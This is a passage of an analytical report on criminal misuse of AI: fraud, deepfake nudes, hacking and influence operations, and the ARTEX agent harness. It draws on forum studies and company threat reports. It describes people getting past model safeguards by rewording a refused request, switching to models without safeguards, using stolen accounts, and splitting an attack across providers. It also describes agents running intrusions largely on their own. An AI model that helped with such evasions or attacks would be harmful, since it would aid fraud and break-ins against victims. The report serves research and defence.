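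The database can contain far fewer entries than there are actual events. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, cite more than 22,000 complaints of AI-enabled fraud to the FBI in 2025, with reported losses of over $893 million. The database has 132 cases of AI fraud worldwide for the same year. One entry can also cover thousands of victims, like the one on fake investment advertisements that took 500 million kronor from 5,000 Swedes. The FBI's figure is also uncertain because victims often cannot tell whether the person who deceived them used AI.

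Journalists also favour harms that are easy to show and explain, such as a fake video of a prime minister. Marchal and colleagues note that reporters may never hear of an offender who uses AI to hide malicious code from a filter, and that companies may keep such attacks private. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) finds a similar bias in 1,331 incidents involving children. Malicious uses among these incidents rose sharply between 2023 and 2025, but visible and alarming harms are more likely to become public than slow ones such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that embarrassment and fear of further harm also discourage victims from reporting fraud and abuse.

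Whether news coverage of AI incidents seems to be rising or falling depends on the comparison. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that has collected about 19,565 AI incidents and hazards from the news. It notes that incidents seem to attract more attention than they used to but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

### Sexual images: when a tool makes misuse easy

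AI-made sexual images of real people are probably the clearest case in which neither model capability nor ingenuity limits misuse much. Image models have been good enough for years, and the idea is simple enough to occur to schoolchildren. The offender needs only a photograph of the victim and a tool that doesn't block the request. Atherton lists seven school cases among the 108 entries added to the database between November 2025 and January 2026. In one, somebody reportedly made and sold sexual images of at least 400 minors at a school in Zacatecas, Mexico.

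For a time, it was still difficult to get a tool to comply. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of criminal forums, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) quote a seller who in 2023 offered to turn customers' photographs of women into nude images for a dollar each, or $75 for 90. They infer that the safeguards on mainstream tools were working at least somewhat, since buyers would be unlikely to pay for something they could easily do themselves. They suggest that researchers could track such prices over time to measure how well safeguards hold.

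That obstacle largely disappeared in late December 2025, when Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began producing sexualised images of real adults and children at users' request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The estimate is rough and does not separate altered photographs of real people from invented figures, but it suggests that Grok made far more images than any forum seller charging a dollar each could have. The AI Incident Database recorded the main episode as a single entry.

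Grok made existing technology more accessible by putting a compliant tool inside a network that already held the victims' photographs and an audience for the results, so nobody had to invent anything to misuse it. Hughes and colleagues distinguish between a model that a user must work hard to misuse and one that any untrained person can misuse at once. Both can produce the same image, but the second leads to far more such images.

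Surveys give a better idea of how widespread the harm is because they do not depend on press coverage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a ten-country survey in which 2.2 per cent of respondents said that somebody had generated intimate images of them without their consent. In Britain, 15 per cent of adults reported seeing deepfake pornography.

Governments have responded by trying to restrict access. A European Union ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Under the wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), nobody may sell, deploy or use an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The law also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Companies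 that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers must build in adequate safeguards before putting a system on the European market (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable from within the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge a law, but the ban will probably work better against a company like X, which has European revenue to lose, than against an anonymous website. It will be even harder to enforce against someone who runs an open-weight model at home. If most offenders are casual, as the school cases suggest, cutting off the easy tools could prevent much of the harm even if determined offenders find other ways.

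### Smart glasses and assembly skill

Identifying strangers on the street required more work than making a fake nude. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated a system that showed a wearer of smart glasses a passer-by's identity and personal details such as a home address. They connected the glasses to a language model and to existing face-search and personal-records services, without building a new model. The students said they wanted to warn the public, and they did not release the software.

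Stalkers could have bought or used all of these parts before the demonstration. The idea was not new either, since people had worried about face-recognising glasses for at least a decade. The students contributed the skill to put the parts together, and their decision to keep the software private probably protected people more than the difficulty of the work did.

The publicity also made it widely known that the combination works. A person who had never thought of it now has the idea but still has to build the system, which coding agents have made much easier since 2024. One demonstration cannot show how many would-be stalkers lacked the skill rather than the interest. Evidence on whether offenders look for assembled AI tools, and whether anyone sells them, would help answer that question.

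### What forum members say they do with AI

Hughes and colleagues looked for such a market and found very little of it. Their data come from CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. Anyone can join the forums, whose subjects include hacking, stolen accounts, romance scams, cheating at video games and get-rich-quick schemes. The researchers searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "AI", and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025.

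They used software to sort the threads by topic, then read 3,203 of them. They chose 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary words and letting AI write it). One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

The language model flagged under 3 per cent of the threads. Anyone who read only those would have thought the forums were full of people coding with AI, but the random samples showed that other uses were far more common. The researchers also used the model to label threads in which AI had helped someone past a barrier, but they did not count these labels because they were almost always wrong.

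On the forums, AI mostly helped people who could already program. They used it to save time on routine code, often for a legitimate job or a hobby, where they would previously have searched the web or copied from a reference sheet. Several members said that users have to know enough to notice when the code is wrong and tell the model what to fix. Low-skill members got little from AI and preferred scripts that other people had already written, which are sold on the forums or, once they have lost some of their value, given away. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw.

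Sellers heavily advertised chatbots made specifically for crime until late 2024, and forum members begged for free access, but few described doing anything useful with them. The apparent developers of one well-known product eventually wrote that it offered nothing beyond ChatGPT without restrictions. Members at first had more success bypassing the safeguards of mainstream models, but from late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted no more than a week.

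AI made more difference in businesses that criminals had already automated. Members used it to fill websites with text that would earn advertising revenue, to run fake social media accounts and to keep up conversations in romance scams. Platforms' filters have more trouble recognising text that varies like a person's. Members still described long hours of editing and managing accounts. One guessed in 2023 that if 5,000 people tried to copy a profitable AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail, because the owner's success depended on advertising money and fake followers rather than the images.

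### The preference for ready-made tools

Hughes and colleagues explain these findings by arguing that a lack of technical skill was not holding back this kind of crime. Since the 2000s, specialists have sold fraudulent web pages, attack services and access to hacked computers. Long before ChatGPT, a beginner with a little money could buy what he could not have made himself. On this view, chatbots disappointed low-skill offenders because, as in the invented fraud, a ready-made kit already worked.

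This explanation fits the evidence well, but the researchers also rely on a weaker inference. They argue that if AI had given criminals large gains, somebody would have sold guides and tools for it on the forums, as happened with earlier technologies. They found almost no such trade in AI agents for criminal work. But offenders with a profitable method may keep quiet about it, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. When members asked for bots that could browse websites like a person, others often told them to use a mainstream company's agent, so the trade may also be missing because criminals already get what they need for a monthly subscription.

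The researchers later extended their data to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. Those seven months added nearly 80% as many threads as the previous three years, though wider collection may explain some of the growth. The researchers read 575 threads for this update. From January, many forum members began using Claude for coding, much as legitimate programmers did. They still used it mainly to write ordinary software to support a criminal business, and beginners still complained that they could not get good results.

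Those complaints seem to conflict with the RAND test of April 2026, in which a commercial coding agent solved hacking exercises from simple prompts. The results may differ because an exercise ends once the agent gets in, whereas a fraudster needs software that keeps working for months and that somebody will pay for. Forum members also faced safeguards, and the beginners may not have been using the best models.

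Members of criminal forums seem to have found making money harder than writing code. In 2026 they frequently announced that they had finished a project with AI's help, then complained that they could not make money from it. Others reported falling prices for freelance programming, and some supplemented their income from fraud with low-paid manual work. Romance scammers said potential victims had become more suspicious or had turned to chatbots for company. AI had made parts of the work easier for everyone, and competition had taken away much of the gain.

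### Fraud discussions on Dread

Sundriyal and colleagues studied Dread, one of the largest English-language discussion sites on the dark web, which users reach through the anonymity network Tor. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities concerned with fraud, covering February 2018 to January 2026. They assigned each community to one of six stages that a fraud may pass through, from building technical tools to laundering the money.

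To find discussion of AI, they searched for 32 expressions, including chatbot names, "deepfake" and the names of models sold for crime. They counted each matching post or comment as one AI event and found 1,102, or 0.30 per cent of the collection.

| Stage | What members discuss | Posts and comments | AI events | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and infrastructure | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
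| Data acquisition | Stolen cards and personal data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Methods of fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Fraud against banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Laundering the proceeds | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

Only 8 of the 1,102 events fall in the last two stages. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI has entered this fraud economy through its early communities, where people build knowledge, and is barely present in the later, operational ones. They think this weakens the claim that AI has made serious crime available to everyone.

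The raw count exaggerates the contrast because the last two communities are small. If their members had mentioned AI at the average rate for the whole collection, there would have been about 52 events. But a single hacking community raises that average considerably. The rate across the other five stages is about 0.14 per cent, which would give about 24 events in the last two communities. The actual count of 8 is a third of that, which is still clearly low.

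The split between early and late stages is also less clear than the conclusion suggests. Sundriyal and colleagues class forged documents as a late stage, yet members in that category mentioned AI about as often as those who discussed fraud methods, and twice as often as those who dealt in stolen data. Fraudsters may want AI to make fake identity documents, which would fit the news reports, where impersonation is the most common use.

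Mentions rose from one or two a month to more than 25 after ChatGPT's release. The first operational event in the banking community came in May 2024, 18 months after the release, and the first in the laundering community came in February 2025, after 27 months. Sundriyal and colleagues propose these delays as a first estimate of how long a new technology takes to go from discussion to operational use. With three events in one community and five in the other, the dates could easily have been very different by chance.

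Another of their findings bears more directly on assembly skill. Of the 50,761 accounts, 71.6 per cent took part in only one stage, and just 89 were active in all three late stages and at least one early one. Most people on Dread do not seem to assemble a whole fraud alone. They may buy the parts they lack or work with someone who has them, so an AI system that connected the stages would replace an existing trade.

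### Talk about AI and use of AI

Hughes and colleagues found that AI mattered more for fraud and fake accounts than for hacking, while on Dread most of the talk about AI was in the hacking community. These findings seem to conflict partly because the CrimeBB forums cover romance scams and advertising schemes, which the nine Dread communities largely do not. The studies also measured different things. Hughes and colleagues read the threads to see what people said they had done, and found that much of the talk about AI and hacking was speculation, requests for free access or discussion of the news. The Dread study used a word search, which counts all of that as AI events.

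Forum posts are just as likely to understate how much criminals use AI. A fraudster who has a chatbot polish his messages to a bank has no reason to mention it when he asks other members about the bank's security checks. The search terms used on Dread also left out the word "AI" on its own, so the search would have missed posts that referred to the technology only that way. People may also mention AI less as it becomes ordinary, even if they use it more. Hughes and colleagues think this happened with AI-written web articles. Members discussed them heavily in 2023 but less and less afterwards, apparently because the method had begun to work.

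Sundriyal and colleagues say they cannot tell whether AI is of little use in the late stages, has not yet spread there, or is used there by people who do not discuss it on a semi-public forum. Records of banned accounts can help here because they show what people asked a model to do rather than what they told one another.

Both studies also leave out the offenders who might do the most damage. Organised groups have little need for an open forum, and many criminals have moved to private channels on services such as Telegram and Discord. The findings apply best to beginners and small-time operators, who are most likely to lack skill. Up to mid-2026, these offenders mostly wanted ready-made tools. Automated hacking tools offered them AI in that form, but spread only in the autumn, after both sets of data end.

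## Misuse records from AI companies and security firms

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified each account's activity using the nonprofit MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods, yielding 13,873 observations.

Like the fraudsters on Dread, these hackers used AI mostly in the early stages of an attack. About 69 per cent had Claude help build tools, usually malicious software. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The low number is not proof that Claude was bad at the later work, because an attacker who never gets into a network has no reason to ask what to do there, and safeguards may have stopped some who did ask.

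Anthropic banned more hackers than the 832 in this study. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which leaves out people who gave up early and people Anthropic caught at once. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a North Korean group that opened four accounts. The company banned two of them before the group sent a prompt, and the group abandoned the others. Nobody can classify the methods of attackers like these, so the study by Guru and colleagues contains little evidence about people safeguards stopped.

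### A score that adds its parts

Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three parts: the threat the person seemed to pose, how much the model contributed to the harm they wanted, and the actual or potential impact. Because the parts are added, an account can still score above zero when one of them is zero. The invented cases below use a simpler scale of 0 to 10 for each part.

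| Invented case | Threat from the person | Model's contribution | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A curious beginner accidentally produces a working attack program | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| A determined criminal has a working program but no known victim | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| A fairly capable attacker has broken into a company | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 216 |

Guru and colleagues justify adding with cases much like the first two. But the sum ranks all three people equally, even though only the third has hurt anyone. A rise in such scores means that more accounts look worrying, but not necessarily that more attacks have succeeded.

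The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the increase, but it could in principle explain all of it. Suppose that half of all malicious users were medium risk or higher throughout the year. If investigators at first documented a quarter of these users and half of the low-risk ones, 33 per cent of the documented users would have been medium risk or higher. If they later documented 64 per cent of the riskier users and still half of the others, the share would have risen to 56 per cent even though the users had not changed.

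What people asked for also changed, which suggests that at least some of the rise was real. Requests to develop attack tools fell by 12 per cent between the two halves of the year, while two kinds of request that imply access to a victim's network rose by 6 and 9 per cent. Guru and colleagues also saw more low- and mid-skilled people using Claude during live intrusions. These shifts are modest, and better detection could have affected them too.

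### Technical skill and orchestration

The study's most surprising result is that technical sophistication was a poor guide to the rest of a person's risk score. Guru and colleagues rated each person's sophistication and compared it with their risk score, excluding sophistication from the score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in sophistication account for roughly 8 per cent (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of different methods a person used was an equally poor guide, with a correlation of 0.27.

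If operating skill were still what limited hackers, one might expect a stronger relationship between skill and danger. But the way accounts entered the study could have weakened it. If investigators notice an account when its owner is obviously skilled or the requests are obviously dangerous, unskilled people with mild requests would be missing, and skill and danger would look less closely related among the rest than they are among offenders as a whole. The score is also a poor measure of how much people achieved, because it reflects what they tried to do with Claude and what might have come of it.

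Guru and colleagues argue that orchestration now separates the most dangerous hackers from the rest. Their main example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. The campaign received the maximum score of 100, yet the group used 30 methods, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had a harness that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another.

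The 832 accounts provide much less support for this conclusion than for the one about skill. MITRE's catalogue has no entry for orchestration, as Guru and colleagues point out, so their classification could not measure it across the accounts. The claim relies heavily on one campaign and on the investigators' knowledge of other serious cases. It is also partly a forecast, since they expect the harness to become the main difference once attackers commonly use AI inside victims' networks. That depends on good harnesses staying hard to get. By September, Anthropic was reporting that several criminal operations had run on publicly available harnesses or adaptations of them.

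### Offenders with different levels of skill

Anthropic's case studies contain more detail about what individual offenders could do on their own. Like the weapons cases, these are notable rather than typical, but the offenders had very different amounts of training.

| Offender and year of report | Apparent skill without AI | What Claude did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean remote workers, 2025 | Little; they seemed unable to write basic code | Programming, interview preparation and office messages | Paid engineering jobs at Western companies |
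| Ransomware seller in Britain, 2025 | Seemed unable to write the difficult parts | Wrote and repaired the product | Kits on sale for $400 to $1,200 |
| Extortionist, 2025 | Unclear; supplied his or her own preferred methods | Broke into networks, chose data to steal and helped set ransoms | At least 17 organisations potentially affected in a month |
| Lone hacktivist, 2026 | Unclear | Helped find a way in and build a search engine for stolen data | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
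| Chinese-speaking group with two undergraduates, 2026 | Computing students, one with experience at a security company | Searched for software flaws and surveyed targets | About 50 targets and a few confirmed break-ins |
| Chinese state-backed group, 2025 | Probably high | Most of the work in an espionage campaign | About 30 targets and a few successes |
| Russian espionage operators, 2026 | High | Automated much of the operation and rebuilt tools that security products had detected | More than 20 targets, and hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data |

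The North Korean workers are the best evidence that a model can replace operating skill. North Korea used to train such workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could place abroad. Anthropic found workers who held engineering jobs, some reportedly at Fortune 500 companies, but asked Claude to explain simple code and ordinary workplace small talk. About 80 per cent of their use of Claude was consistent with already having a job. Their requests were also hard for safeguards to catch, because nearly all would have been innocent from anyone else.

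The ransomware seller apparently depended on Claude just as much. Anthropic thinks this person could not have written the encryption or fixed faults without it. But a competent programmer who delegates everything to a model can leave much the same record as an incompetent one, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic also describes what the seller offered, which doesn't prove that anyone used the ransomware successfully.

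This seller advertised on Dread, among other sites. The study of Dread counted posts that mentioned AI, so it would have missed an advertisement for AI-written ransomware that did not mention AI. The buyers did not need to use AI or know that the seller had used it. AI can therefore add to crime on a forum whose members rarely talk about AI.

Anthropic presents the hacktivist (a hacker with political aims) as proof that AI can turn a low-level activist into the equivalent of an advanced hacking group. This person attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Working alone, the hacktivist built a platform where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement by name, and filled it with tens of millions of stolen records. Few individuals could have done that much so quickly before coding agents. But the hacktivist also exploited a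 previously undocumented software flaw and designed a system to run on stolen AI accounts, which would be unusual for a beginner even with Claude's help.

Calling the Hunan group students is slightly misleading for the same reason. One of the two undergraduates had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group had AI agents search for flaws even when its members were away, and one of its programmes produced more than a dozen possible discoveries in a month. The members knew what to look for, and Claude let their small team search many places at once.

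Anthropic says that state-backed groups and small criminal ones now differ mainly in intent, not sophistication. Its cases support a more limited claim. People with little training did work that legitimate programmers do every day, and people with some training ran operations that used to need a team. None of the major break-ins clearly involved someone who started with no technical knowledge. Such cases may still be rare, or Anthropic may not have documented them.

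### Prompt logs that attackers left behind

Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research group, concluded instead that an attacker's existing skill largely determines how much they can accomplish with AI (Biasini, 2026). Biasini's *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* describes records of attackers' conversations with AI coding tools. The attackers had accidentally exposed these records online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

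The least skilled people in the logs often contributed nothing beyond a desire to succeed. One asked a model to find critical flaws of every kind and told it to be creative, but didn't suggest where to look. Biasini expects such users to produce reports of little value and to be unable to answer follow-up questions about them. A more experienced security tester let a model run more than 500 commands. In one attack, the model tried about 1.9 million passwords, and none worked.

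People with moderate skill did better. A French-speaking attacker, whom Biasini rates as a novice-to-intermediate programmer but a more capable operator, used AI to build a system for stealing login details. Its target list contained 9,180 computers, and the attacker collected data from 54 of them, or about 0.6 per cent. Such a low success rate can still be profitable because each automated attempt takes little effort.

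Another operator understood bulk email well but could hardly program, and used AI to build a platform that could handle tens of millions of addresses. In much of the record, the model is repairing faults caused by its own earlier changes. The operator often noticed that a figure was implausible and sent the model back to investigate, which someone who knew nothing about email might not have done. At the top of the range, one private toolkit ran break-ins from start to finish without human action, and its operators compromised a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia.

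The Talos findings do not directly contradict the correlation of 0.28, because Guru and colleagues scored how worrying an account was, while Biasini looked at the quality of what attackers built and whether it worked. A novice and an expert can ask for equally dangerous things and get very different results. If this explains the difference, the banned accounts show that AI has led less skilled people to attempt ambitious projects, many of which turn out badly, judging by the Talos logs.

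Biasini's evidence has its own circularity, because the researchers judged the attackers' skill mostly from the same logs they used to judge their success. An attacker whose project failed for reasons other than a lack of skill could therefore have looked less skilled. The sample also favours careless attackers, because careful ones did not leave their records exposed, so it may contain too few of the best attackers.

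The case of a Turkish-speaking attacker in the logs illustrates a different mistake, which is to count a crime as AI-enabled because the criminal used AI. The attacker mined cryptocurrency on up to 582 hijacked computers and used AI throughout the server where the scheme was based, but Biasini found no direct evidence that AI had helped create or run the mining tools. The attacker also wanted one AI agent to take instructions by phone and direct several others, but there is no sign that this system ever worked. The attacker had the idea but seems to have lacked the skill or time to build it.

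### What people still decided

People did little of the work in some of these operations. MSSP Alert's *Google*, an article about hackers' growing use of AI, reports Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the November 2025 espionage campaign. People stepped in at four to six critical points in each hacking attempt.

Raising the AI's share of the work from 80 to 90 per cent could double the number of attacks an operator can attempt. If the AI's share takes none of the operator's time, an operator who still does 20 per cent of the work can run five times as many attempts as before, one who does 10 per cent can run ten times as many, and one who does 5 per cent can run twenty times as many. These figures are only rough upper limits, because they assume that the percentages refer to human working time and that neither money nor targets run out. They suggest that removing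 the last few human decisions could add more attacks than automating the first half of the work did.

Anthropic reports that in the 2026 cases people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. The Russian operators mostly intervened to improve their automated workflows. The Hunan group surveyed foreign governments automatically but concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims in China.

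It is unclear whether people kept these decisions because the models could not make them. In the 2025 extortion case, Claude chose which data to steal and analysed victims' finances to work out how much they could pay. The criminal could have made those judgements but apparently preferred to delegate them. A spy has more reason to keep control of targeting, because breaking into the wrong ministry could cause a diplomatic crisis. In such cases the human share of the work reflects motive more than what the model can do.

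In some of the most serious break-ins of 2026, a person directed every step, so Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as separate. Autonomy lets an attacker reach more victims at lower cost, while the damage to each victim depends on who they are and what the attacker takes. The company says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. Most began with stolen passwords, known flaws or deceptive messages. Little in these records suggests that a shortage of original ideas was holding the attackers back.

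### Why the strongest models are missing

All the hacking cases in the September report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable classes, Fable and Mythos. Attackers may not have needed anything better, or safeguards and restricted access may have kept them off the newer models. Only the second explanation suggests that attackers would do more harm with a stronger model.

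The speed of the break-ins supports the first explanation. One attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and another began stealing data from a software company within hours of getting in. Attackers like these had little to gain from a better model, at least against those victims. However, Anthropic selected successful operations. The Talos logs include many failures, such as a long, failed attempt to take over a video server, and a more capable model might have made some of those succeed.

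At least one attacker clearly wanted a better model than those already available. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial technology companies went after roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The stated aim was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker tried more than a dozen approaches, and all failed. This is hard to reconcile with the view that older models were enough for every attacker, though one case doesn't show what most attackers wanted.

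Attackers who use stolen accounts have no financial reason to choose a weaker model, because they aren't paying the bill. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's access to Claude, and several criminals switched to a victim's AI account as soon as they had broken in. If they still used a weaker model, the better one may have refused, may not have existed yet, or may not have been included in the account. Mythos Preview, for example, was not open to the general public when Anthropic began testing it with selected partners.

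Both explanations are probably right for different attackers. Older models were good enough for people who wanted any poorly protected victim, while safeguards and limited access mattered more to those with harder targets. The number of hacking requests that Fable refused would be better evidence than the absence of successful misuse, because it would show whether many attackers had tried the model and failed or few had tried it at all. Anthropic's finding also covers only the misuse it detected, and attackers sophisticated enough to benefit most from Fable might be the best at hiding their activity.

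Attackers' demand for AI access has grown. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, a summary of Google's September 2026 report on misuse, says that underground prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled during the year. The increase may mean more buyers or fewer stolen accounts, but either way attackers value AI access and don't have enough of it. This fits CrowdStrike's view that the cost of tokens limits large campaigns, a limit attackers can get around by stealing access.

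### Influence operations with small audiences

Hackers can often profit as soon as they break into a system, but propagandists need an audience, and AI has helped them much less with that. Anthropic describes nine influence operations, which it defines as covert or deceptive efforts to change what people believe or do. It measured their reach on the Breakout Scale, a standard six-category scale whose first category covers material that stayed in one community on one platform.

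| Operation | What Claude helped produce | Reach category |
|---|---|---|
| A French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | 2 |
| A Turkish company's platform for influencing politics in Malaysia | Software to run about 1,000 fake accounts, and false dossiers | 2 |
| One person's fake news operation in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
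| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, manuals and posts in several languages | 3 |
| A Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts and staff contracts for a radio station | 4 |

The most striking failure is the French agency's network, which could rewrite one news story in opposite political directions for different countries and had more than 250 fake commenters to promote the results. But most of its articles attracted very little response from real people. The Bangladeshi operator had automated nearly everything from inventing the story to scheduling the video, but Anthropic found no sign that the videos spread beyond a set of accounts on three platforms.

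The Russian operation reached more people because it already had a radio station. It also traded for airtime on the national broadcaster, and allied outlets repeated its stories. Four people who worked with Russian state media likewise used Claude to write for channels whose audiences predated AI. Still, one of the posts Anthropic traced had only about 2,000 views, though other material aired on television.

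Distribution limited the effect of these operations far more than writing did. A better model would have given the French agency more polished articles for the same small readership. Hackenburg and colleagues saw a similar limit on political persuasion by chatbot. Someone who already controls a broadcaster doesn't have this problem, so AI is more useful to established propagandists than to newcomers.

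The audiences may look smaller because Anthropic removed several operations, including the French network, before they could build a following, and because it cannot see what happens to material after it leaves Claude. Reach is also a crude measure of harm. A false story that sways a few hundred voters in a close local election may matter more than one that millions of people see and ignore. In the Iranian cases and others, Claude also helped compile files on opposition politicians and activists, which can endanger those people even without an audience.

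Refusals changed some of this work but did not end it. Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them, so the operator wrote the stories with anonymous sources instead. When Claude objected to a false dossier on a Malaysian politician, the company asked again in milder terms and kept building its platform.

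### Google's reports and the use of several models

Google can observe people who misuse its Gemini models, and its security business, Mandiant, investigates break-ins regardless of which model the attacker used. Google's reports during 2026 describe a rapid change. In February, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that AI was making attackers more productive at research, deception and writing malicious software. In May, Google described attackers' use of AI as "industrial scale".

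By September attackers were giving agents larger parts of the job. CyberInsider reports that one criminal used a group of AI agents to build and launch a large operation to steal login details in under six hours. Reporters interpreted the same findings differently. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, stressed what weaker attackers could now do. The National CIO Review says in its summary that the advantage so far is efficiency, because attackers finish familiar tasks with less of their own time. The second reading describes a smaller change, but saving time also makes these operations practical for people who would never have spent weeks on them.

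In November Google reported that it had for the first time seen attackers find and exploit software flaws without a human in the loop. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, explains that the evidence came from a server its operator had left exposed. A system on the server compared the code of popular web applications before and after a fix was announced to look for the flaw, then wrote and ran an attack. A person still had to build the system and pay for it. Google says that such break-ins work the same way as before, but that their speed and scale make them difficult for defenders.

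Markovic also cites Google's count of attacks on flaws that the software's makers did not yet know about, which rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 22 in August 2026. AI is a plausible cause of the increase, but the count does not separate flaws found with AI from those found without it, and one unusually busy month could exaggerate the trend. Defenders also have to sort through many AI-written attack programs that do not work.

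The companies that publish these findings have a commercial interest in them. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) both announces the November findings and promotes a Google security product. Cisco's customers have more reason to buy its defences if they believe, as Biasini told Axios, that they should not trust the safeguards in AI models. Alarming cases make Anthropic's models look powerful and support its arguments for safety measures, but they also embarrass the company because its product helped the criminals.

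Some findings deserve more weight because they go against the publisher's interest. Anthropic has little to gain from reporting that Claude set ransoms, or that one criminal used a stolen account for about three weeks. Google could have made its November report more alarming by leaving out the familiar mechanics. The firms use different evidence but broadly agree that AI has made known attacks faster and cheaper. They are less reliable on how common such attacks are, since none has a representative sample.

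None of them can see all use of open-weight models either. In the Talos logs, a Spanish-speaking attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a mainstream model to help break into cryptocurrency-related apps, then switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work quickly. The mainstream company's records would show a refusal, although the attacker went on to copy a database with more than 1,300 users. If attackers often switch models after a refusal, company records make safeguards look more effective than they are. We can't estimate how often this happens from the logs, because they came mostly from people who used mainstream companies' models.

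The server that Google found was connected to several leading commercial models and to others running locally. Each AI company would have seen only the requests sent to its own model, and perhaps nothing that looked like a complete attack. Attackers who divide their work this way need some skill to put the pieces together, but they can increasingly download software that does it for them. Google saw both criminals and suspected Chinese spies using open-source harnesses built for security testing, of which ARTEX has drawn the most attention. These programs still "trade stealth for velocity", according to Markovic's account of the report, and leave traces that make them easier to catch. An attacker who wants to stay hidden in a well-defended network may therefore still need skills that the software does not replace.

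## ARTEX, an automated hacking tool that spread in 2026

ARTEX is a free harness for penetration testing. A tester gives it a goal in ordinary language, and a group of AI agents plans the work and carries it out. It relies on an external model such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on 26 July 2026, and attackers began using it within weeks.

Some of the attackers in Anthropic's and Google's records had the skill to build their own systems. ARTEX users could rely on its developer's skill instead. If a shortage of that skill had been holding hackers back, the release of ARTEX should have led to more attacks, including some by people who could never have built such a system themselves. Attacks did increase, but there is much less evidence that newcomers were behind them.

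### Ten weeks in public

On 7 October, the security firm CrowdStrike published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), which linked the tool to a theft of data from South Korean financial institutions. The next day the developer withdrew the project from public view, said it would no longer be open source and denied responsibility for other people's crimes. By then people had made more than 12,000 copies, according to Zorz's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). Making a copy takes almost no effort, so many of them may never have run the tool.

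The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) gives a closer measure of actual use. People operate ARTEX from a control panel, and many of these panels are visible on the open internet. Researchers found 8,427 of them between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 (90 per cent) first appeared after the developer withdrew the project. Fewer than ten new panels appeared each week in August, compared with between 900 and 1,300 a week after the withdrawal.

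Many of the panels belong to researchers and professional testers, so the count does not show how many criminals use ARTEX. The software company WorkOS, for example, began using ARTEX to check its own systems after an ARTEX agent had broken into one of them. The researchers also counted internet addresses, so a panel that moved to a new server appears twice. Half of the panels were reachable for no more than about eight days, possibly because people tried the tool and lost interest, or because they moved it to avoid detection. But the count leaves out every panel that its owner kept private.

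The Hacker News presents the growth as the opposite of what the withdrawal was meant to achieve. The withdrawal failed to contain the tool, but it may have had little to do with the growth. News of the South Korean attack came out the same week, and somebody published an English translation on the day the original disappeared. Either could have attracted thousands of users whatever the developer did. The developer also had no control over the copies already on other people's computers.

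### Who used it

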